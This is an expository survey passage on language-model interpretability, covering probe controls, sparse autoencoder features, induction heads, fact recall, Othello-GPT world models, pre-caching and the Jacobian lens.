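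Selectivity has its own weakness, which is that it falls when the word's identity is easier to read from a layer, because random tags are then easier to memorise. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe is less selective on layer 1 than on layer 2 (26.0 against 31.4), even though it is slightly more accurate there (97.2% against 96.6%). Conditional probing still puts layer 1 marginally ahead, and it is the better guide to what a layer adds because it supplies the word to both probes.

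*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar difficulty. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind control tasks, which is that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

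Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will work. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can tell states that work from those that don't. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

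The usual control task only detects memorisation. It would not detect that a probe for lying merely responds to a copied instruction to deceive. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that a representation encodes the property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, probed Llama models for the meanings of words. As controls, they used random labels and the model's activations on each probed word in isolation. The second control is stricter than using the embedding, because it also accounts for whatever the layers add to the word in every text. Attention in these models only runs backward, so activations from earlier words can't depend on a later one. In five-word sentences, probes for a property of the later word did badly on those earlier activations. A probe that succeeded there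 would have been exploiting some regularity in the dataset.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Hewitt argues in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* that a system knows something if and only if it makes that thing easier to predict. By that standard, even an untrained network knows a good deal. A wide layer of neurons with random weights would almost certainly make XOR linearly readable, since this takes only one neuron whose outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) have a different sum from its outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). Random attention also mixes earlier tokens into the running vector, so the same token gets different activations in different texts. An untrained transformer can therefore pass both the comparison of two texts and the token-deletion test.

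The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features, then judged whether marked tokens in texts fitted the descriptions.

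In the largest model, the AUROC of these judgements was about the same for trained and random weights. It fell to near chance only in a control that replaced a token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token occurred. In the smallest model, the AUROC was noticeably lower for random weights. Bricken and colleagues had also found earlier that scores differed between trained and random weights in a one-layer transformer.

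A high score, then, doesn't show that a feature is the result of learning. But Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread increased from layer to layer in the trained models, while features from random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which helps explain the high scores. The text may also be partly responsible, since most concepts occur rarely and random layers may preserve that sparse structure. Heap and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

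### Features that stand for the current token

Most features in Riggs's first dictionary responded to single words, and such features are also common in later autoencoders. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in RES-JB, a widely used set of autoencoders for the model GPT-2 small, rebuild common single tokens and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

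*Tokenized SAEs* attributes autoencoders' tendency to learn short token sequences to both the training data and the activations. A few short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so an autoencoder reduces its error most by learning those. The activations also resemble what the model produces when it sees only the last token or the last few. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens usually give a good approximation of the full activation. But a forum post on the same method, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, stresses that these approximations are close only in squared error and do not let the model predict equally well. A computed feature can be a small part of the activation vector and still be essential to the output.

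Their remedy is to take the token out of the autoencoder's job. They add a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat h_t = b + \sum_i f_i(h_t)\,d_i + T(x_t)$$

$T(x_t)$ is the table's entry for the current token. Before training, Dooms and Wilhelm set it to a scaled copy of the activation that the model produces when the input is just the start-of-text marker and that token. The encoder does not change. The table captures much of the part of the activation that depends only on the token, so the features can specialise in the rest.

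On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Training was six to ten times faster across the layers tested. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated features from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning) without knowing which autoencoder they came from. The table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of autoencoder and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another, but this is weak evidence because they rated only 20 features from each. According to the forum post, the new autoencoders also generally have more features that never activate usefully, between 10% and 50% in layers 5 to 10.

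Two studies from 2026 count single-token features using a much narrower definition. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models. Their main count includes a feature only if one complete word clearly dominates its strongest activations. They report that such features make up 1.48% of the features in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B.

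Different definitions account for much of the gap between these percentages and those of Dooms and Wilhelm. In GPT-2 small, the complete-word requirement alone cuts the count from 4,227 to 364. Dooms and Wilhelm also include features that cover several similar tokens. Cho and colleagues also divide the count from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer, which is unusual. The 364 features are only 0.12% of all 294,912.

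About 91% of those 364 features belong to layer 0, the first layer, where one would expect token identity to be most prominent. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (ICLR 2026) reports the same concentration across 3.5 million features. It also reports that such features are about 46 times as common in the GemmaScope family of autoencoders as in the LlamaScope family, for models of similar size. Some of that difference may come from how the features were counted. Cho and colleagues found almost none in LlamaScope when they looked at activations, which a conversion step had altered, but found 2,872 when they compared the features' directions with the embeddings.

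A feature that only represents the token can still matter to the model. Cho and colleagues found that deleting single-token features lowered the model's score for the token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. After deletions in LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, whereas deletions in the other autoencoder families did more lasting damage on the same base model.

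### Supposed reasoning features

To find a feature of reasoning or deception, researchers usually compare texts that have the property with texts that don't, and pick the features whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this approach in 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature into web text, for example three single tokens or one sequence of three.

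Between 45% and 90% of the features responded to at least one way of inserting the tokens. That range includes small effects and uses each feature's strongest result across the insertion methods. In the 14 configurations of the main analysis, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect. A feature that responds this way to "wait" or "let" may have little to do with the reasoning around those words.

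For 248 features that had passed the insertion test, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and then write counterexamples. Gemini produced texts without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half its maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept it below 5% of the maximum. Many features responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal tone of a textbook. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. However, the test was demanding, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even a useful but imperfect detector might have failed.

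The paper also proves a theorem about why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. It assumes that an activation during reasoning consists of a cue, which always lies along one direction, and a varied remainder spread over many directions. The L1 penalty reduces the strength of every direction by a fixed amount and removes directions weaker than that amount. The cue remains, but a thinly spread remainder disappears almost entirely. The squared length of what is left of the remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

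Suppose the cue and the remainder each have a length of about 1 and the penalty removes 0.2 from each direction. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its energy. The remainder keeps about half of its energy if it is spread over four directions, but about 1% if it is spread over 100, where a typical strength is 0.1. These losses occur even though the autoencoder in the theorem has all the right directions available.

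Ma and colleagues present this as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how autoencoders train. They also note that the model might represent reasoning across many features at once, or non-linearly, and that tests of single features would miss both. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the usual way of picking reasoning features, but much weaker evidence that the model has no internal representation of reasoning.

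### Changing what the autoencoder learns from

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue that the fault lies with the autoencoders. Ordinary training treats each token's activation as a separate example, although the topic of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. Their version reserves 20% of the features for what changes slowly, and adds a loss term that rewards these features for being similar at neighbouring tokens and different between unrelated texts.

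In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with exam questions from many subjects, the reserved features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the features of an existing autoencoder grouped them mainly by part of speech. This shows that the activations contained topic information that the existing autoencoder had given little weight. But averaging the embeddings of a passage would already reveal a good deal about its subject, so the network may need to do little more than copy information between tokens to produce a topic feature.

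In a harder test, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, average activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training the autoencoder. One version reconstructs that average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, which favours content that the two passages share. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, 34.8% of randomly sampled features from the first version represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary autoencoder.

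They then looked for backtracking, where a writer abandons one line of reasoning for another, in texts without the usual cues such as "wait". The same version found 66% of the cases. The ordinary autoencoder found less than 5%, as did a temporal one, so encouraging neighbouring features to agree was not enough to detect backtracking here. The result suggests the activations contain information about backtracking that autoencoders trained on single tokens tend to miss. A conditional probe with the passage's average embedding as its baseline would show how much of that information comes from the layers and how much from the remaining words.

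## How a network builds features from context

In a model's first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In later layers, it can encode a character count, the layout of a game board, or a fact that the text never states. The network builds these features by copying information between positions, combining that information, and recalling facts stored in its weights.

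### Copying: previous-token and induction heads

A previous-token head copies each token's identity to the next position. Riggs's "[word] and [word]" feature may be mostly such a copy.

Another head can use this information to continue a repeated pattern. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and called them induction heads. Suppose a text reads A B C D A, where each letter is a token. The model predicts B as follows:

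1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from B to the first A and writes "the previous token is A" at B. It does the same at every other position, so C gets "the previous token is B".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the last A from the current token. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query for A therefore matches the key at B, which gets most of the attention.
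3. The head's value at B carries B's own identity. The head adds this at the last A, in a form that raises the score of B as the next token.

One attention layer isn't enough, because the key at B could depend only on B and its position. So a query for A would match the first A and bring back A instead of the token after it.

Elhage and colleagues tested these heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which tokens usually follow each other doesn't help. The heads still attended to the right place. The information that reaches the last A is a copy of B's identity, which was already in B's embedding. But to choose B as the source, the head had to compare tokens by matching queries with keys.

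### Joining word pieces

A tokeniser splits many rare words, and the embedding of the last piece doesn't identify the whole word. The network can fix this by copying the first piece to the position of the last one, where a neuron like the one in the XOR example responds only if both pieces are present. The neuron then adds a vector for the whole word.

Suppose a tokeniser split "carpet" and "target" in the middle:

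| | **pet** | **get** |
|---|---|---|
| **car** | word | not a word |
| **tar** | not a word | word |

The true and false equations followed the same pattern. If the layers had only copied the first piece, no linear readout could score both real words above "carget" and "tarpet". So if a linear probe at the last piece can do this, the network has combined the two pieces. If the network learned to combine them, the same probe should do worse on an untrained copy of the model.

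Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that many autoencoder features in GPT-2 small reconstruct common token pairs. Their estimate fits this account but is weaker evidence, because an autoencoder's encoder can respond to two copied tokens at once even if the network never combined them.

### Counting characters

Some documents break their lines at a fixed width. To continue one correctly, a model has to predict when the next word won't fit, even though it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

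If the line width is 20 characters and the line so far is "The river bank", the line has 14 characters and room for 6 more. The word "flooded" needs 8 with its space, so a line break should come first. To predict the break, the model needs the lengths of the tokens since the last break, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the network adds up token lengths to get a character count, and that attention heads then transform this count to compare it with the line width. They confirmed the mechanism with causal interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, and compared these sequences to visual illusions.

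The network represents character counts as points along a curve in a space of a few dimensions, rather than as a single direction whose strength grows with every character. Each feature in a family of sparse features is active on one stretch of that curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

Storing the character count along a curve, rather than a straight line, lets a linear readout peak at a count in the middle of the range. If the network stored only the count $n$, any linear readout would be highest at one end of the range, so it could not pick out 14 from both smaller and larger counts. If the network stored the pair $(n, n^2)$, the readout $28n - n^2$ would peak at 14, where it equals 196, compared with 195 at both 13 and 15. The curve in Claude is not this parabola, but it helps for the same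 reason.

An observer who looks for a single "line length" direction would get an incomplete picture. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the line-wrapping task on open models and compares the features involved with automatically written descriptions of them, which are sometimes wrong. It also finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

### Recalling a fact that the text leaves out

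Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) presents an attribution graph for this prompt, a diagram of which features activate which others on the way to an output. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these features promote "Austin".

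Such a graph comes from a simplified stand-in for the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model looks up the capital of whatever state these features represent, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. But the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

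Shortcuts make it hard to measure how often models really reason in two steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without recalling the year, just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same texts. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

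*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out such shortcuts by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

A model can therefore know both facts and still fail to combine them. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that a model often retrieves the intermediate entity correctly but doesn't use it in its higher layers. The order of the layers may explain this. Each layer runs only once per token, so if the weights that link Texas to Austin are in layer 10 and "Texas" first appears in layer 15, layer 10 has already run and can't use it. An observer could then read "Texas" from the activations even though it had no effect on the answer.

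More recent models do better at combining facts they already know. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, posted in January 2026, tests models that must answer immediately, without written reasoning. In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, so it has to recall 86 and then radon.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
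| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Progress between versions was uneven, and Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. All of these models are now old. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at reasoning without writing out the steps, which suggests that newer models would score higher.

Smaller models often fail even when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and matches each of them with another person born in the same year. The model must give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and no model reliably did better. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage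 when the prompt had 500 tokens of unrelated text added to it.

These models are much smaller and have to find both facts in the prompt, so their results don't contradict Redwood Research's. But these results show that one clear example in Claude is weak evidence of how often a given model derives unstated facts, or in which situations.

### Tracking a board from moves alone

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. Each move places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves records where players put their discs, but a disc may have flipped several times since.

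In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours.

After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%.

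They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while non-linear probes with one hidden layer did well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes now worked too. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across layers:

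| Probe | Labels | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4–23.1% | 26.7–28.9% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 1.7–11.3% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4–9.1% | 63.0–66.1% |

The first two untrained controls are more informative. They show that the non-linear probe could not work out the board by itself from whatever information about the moves survives in a random network. The control of Nanda and colleagues is suspiciously weak. Its probe did worse than always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game, which ignores the activations and would be wrong only 38.2% of the time.

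The effect of the labels is another case of XOR. Let $s$ be $+1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is, and let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". The colour of a disc, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = s \cdot m$$

A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn. Suppose a layer represents whether a disc is mine or yours ($s$) and whose turn it is ($m$) along two directions. No linear probe can then separate the colours, but a non-linear probe can by multiplying $s$ by $m$. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, which the model represents only indirectly, even though the activations encoded the board. Someone who probes for deception could make the same mistake by choosing labels that seem natural to people but don't match the model's categories.

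The model can identify empty squares by copying earlier moves to the current position, because a square that someone has played on never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer do this. Accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% to 98.9% after the first layer's attention, before any feed-forward layer had run. Which player owns a square is harder to compute, since it depends on the order of moves across the board. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped.

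To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have seen those boards in training, so these results are particularly strong evidence that it works out legal moves from its representation of the board.

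Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. There were 0.10 errors per case when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, compared with about 2.7 without an intervention.

The finding extends to other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence that seven types of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, represent the Othello board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on a mix of Othello and variants with different rules. Directions from a probe for one game could change a model's representation of the board in another game nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe.

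### One coherent board or many local rules

The probes show that Othello-GPT's activations represent the board, but not how the network computes it. A person would keep one board in mind and update it after every move. Othello-GPT can't do that for a whole game, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

Critics argue that the model instead relies on many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron from earlier work that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule of thumb applies to one part of the board and is not a general procedure for flipping discs.

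Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting small decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board. The trees accounted for most of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Replacing neurons with their trees hardly affected the model's accuracy, whereas deleting the neurons greatly reduced it. The other neurons, over half the layer, did not fit a simple rule this well, so such rules are only part of the explanation.

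The model doesn't always need the whole board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it sometimes identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Simpler cues may be enough late in a game, because an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Yet altering the model's internal board late in a game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors per case against 1.988 without the intervention. The model therefore appears to use both the board and simpler cues. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), by three members of the original Othello-GPT team, similarly accepts that the network has an internal model of the board and also uses brittle rules of thumb.

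Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based on how models learn a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained Othello models further on a few examples, and checked whether the models labelled new games according to the board each game led to. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same label to games that lead to the same board, no better than an untrained network. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the untrained network scored 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves.

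*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan and could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. When the researchers changed the position encoded in the activations to another intersection, the model chose a correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with none before the change. An earlier study had concluded that the same model had not learned the city, because the street map reconstructed from its outputs was a tangle.

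Intersections with the same legal turns also had similar directions in this model. Many of its illegal turns happened because these overlapping directions interfered with each other on unusually long routes. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This shows that a model can group situations by their legal moves and still have and use an accurate map, though it doesn't prove that Othello-GPT works the same way.

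The objections therefore count against the claims that the model computes the board with a single general procedure and that it will rely on the board in every new task. They do not count against the results from the linear readout and the interventions. The board's accuracy also depends on the training data. The non-linear probe's best error rate was 9.4% for a model trained on championship games and 1.7% for one trained on random games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar contrast, in which a model trained on random games passed coherence tests that one trained on championship games failed.

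### Which of these features are copied

Most of these features are clearly either copied or derived:

| Feature | Type | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the previous token | Copied | That token |
| B, after A B … A | Copied, from a source that the head has to find | B itself, once the two As match |
| Whole word | Derived | All of its pieces |
| Characters in the line | Derived | Every token since the last line break |
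| Austin as the answer | Derived | "capital", "state" and "Dallas" |
| Empty square in Othello | Copied | Whether the square's token has occurred |
| Owner of a disc | Derived | The order of many moves |

Texas is hard to place in either group. No token in the prompt names it, so attention can't have copied the word. But "Dallas" alone largely determines it, and the embedding of "Dallas" may already contain the state in a form that a linear probe can read. A conditional probe with that embedding as its baseline would show how much the layers add. The replacement experiment shows that the model uses the Texas features, but not where their information came from.

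## How computed features are kept and used

A feature such as Texas can affect the answer only if it lasts until a later step reads it. It can last in the residual stream at its own position, or in the keys and values that later positions read through attention.

### Two places to keep a feature

Layers only add to the residual stream, so what layer 10 writes is still part of the sum at layer 40. A later layer can remove it only by adding a vector that cancels it. If layer 10 adds 1.1 along a feature's direction and layer 25 adds −1.1, the value along that direction returns to what it was before. A feature can also fade gradually, because each part of a layer rescales the stream before using it, and the feature's share shrinks as layers add other vectors.

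The next token starts from its own embedding, so the running vector at "bank" does not carry over to it directly. Later positions can use only the keys and values that attention heads compute from that vector. These don't change once computed, so a token thousands of positions later can use the same keys and values as the next token, provided that a head attends to "bank".

A key and a value have far fewer entries than the running vector, so each head passes on only part of what the vector contains. A head can also read only what earlier layers have written. If the network first writes a feature at "bank" in layer 30, later positions can use it only from layer 31 on.

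A model can also do without storage, by copying the original tokens to a later position and working the feature out again there. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a task in which storing and recomputing look different. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

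If the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. If it is 1, the answer is a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer transformer could calculate $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ in layer 1, even though the answer at that position never depends on it, and add up the stored sines at later positions in layer 2. Or it could fetch the ten raw numbers in layer 2 and calculate all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a single layer.

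The model stored the sines. After layer 1, a linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ but none of the earlier sines, and after layer 2 it could read those too. The probe can't have calculated them itself, because $x_n$ gives a linear probe practically no usable information about $\sin(10x_n)$. The current sine and many of the raw numbers also remained in the running vector after layer 2, although they weren't needed for the output at that position, so a probe there would find features that are merely left over.

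### Preparing for later tokens

Training can lead a model to compute features at one token that help with predictions at later tokens, even though it only scores predictions of the next token. The prediction at token 60 may use keys and values from token 50, and training then adjusts the weights to make those keys and values more useful. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching if the model computes features that don't help at the current position. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the features that help to predict the next token happen to be useful later as well.

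To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens can't change what the model learns to compute at earlier ones. These models failed almost completely on the sine task. Their scaled loss was 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 0.003 to 0.096 for ordinary models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text, by contrast, GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that the information used at later tokens is mostly a by-product of predicting the immediate next token. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size. That comparison is harder to interpret because the Pythia models had ordinary training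 before the myopic training. All the texts were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for computing features that would help much later in a text.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with losses of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the matrices that turn earlier activations into keys and values, but Rofin and colleagues blocked this as well, which made it harder for their models to learn both what to prepare and what to pass on. This stricter restriction may explain much of why the gap was larger, although the models and texts also differed. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on the ordinary and myopic models, so simple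 grammar did not depend on preparation.

A feature can also appear at positions where it is useless, because the network applies the same weights everywhere and a computation that helps at some positions will run at others too. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Circuit sharing and pre-caching together explain why Othello-GPT also represents squares that have no bearing on the next legal move, though less accurately than those that do.

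For the larger Gemma 2 2B, they could not repeat the training, so they deleted sparse autoencoder features from the finished model and compared the effects on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}}$$

$D_j$ is how much the prediction of token $j$ changes when the feature is deleted at position $i$. If the next prediction changes by 0.2 and all the later ones together change by 0.6, $Q$ is 3. Features with very high or very low values of $Q$ were often related to code or other formal text.

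Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from a single activation. These maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on features that mainly serve the next prediction. Reading a future word from an activation doesn't show that the model prepared it, because the words likely to come next have much in common with those likely to come soon after.

How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before the output mainly concerned the next few tokens on sequences from a formal grammar, but contained comparatively more information about later tokens on path-finding problems. An average over ordinary text could therefore hide planning in the few places where it is needed. Rhyming verse is one such place, because the word that ends a line limits which words can lead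 up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes, and a newer method lets researchers look for the planned word directly.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in activation space. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

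$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that describes how a tiny change in each entry of the activation at position $t$ changes each entry of the final running vector at position $t'$, where $t'$ is either $t$ or any later position. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts.

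The averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Suppose that in three texts, a small push changes some entry of the final vector by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 times the size of the push. The average is 0.5, so the effect remains. If the factors are instead 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1, the average is zero and the effect disappears.

If $u_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$, the lens gives that token, apart from the final rescaling, the score

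$$u_v \cdot (J_\ell\, h) = (J_\ell^{\top} u_v)\cdot h$$

The direction for "spider" is therefore $J_\ell^{\top} u_{\text{spider}}$. Adding a small amount of this direction to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words for any activation.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and multiplies the activation directly by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones. The tuned lens trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On a question whose intermediate step was Mars and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at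 predicting the next token, but that is not a drawback for finding steps that the model never writes down.

Anthropic published the work with invited commentaries, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one of them, Nanda explains that a trained map learns everything that tends to follow from the current activation, including conclusions the model computes only in later layers. A Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that later computation.

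*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the open model Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" appears only after layer 26 with the logit lens, while "Spiders" appears at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replace it.

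The lens finds only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise.

Only a small part of an activation lies along these directions. There are more tokens than entries in the residual stream, so all the directions together could rebuild any activation. The researchers therefore counted only those that improved a reconstruction more than random directions would. In the middle layers, about 25 directions typically passed this test. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

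### Swapping one word for another

A word in such a list may have no effect on the answer. Suppose two entries of an activation both record whether the animal is a spider, but later layers read only one of them. A probe on the unused entry would be perfectly accurate, but changing that entry would not affect the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such a feature to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Only a causal intervention can show whether a feature affects the answer.

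The Jacobian lens allows a precise change. The researchers put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

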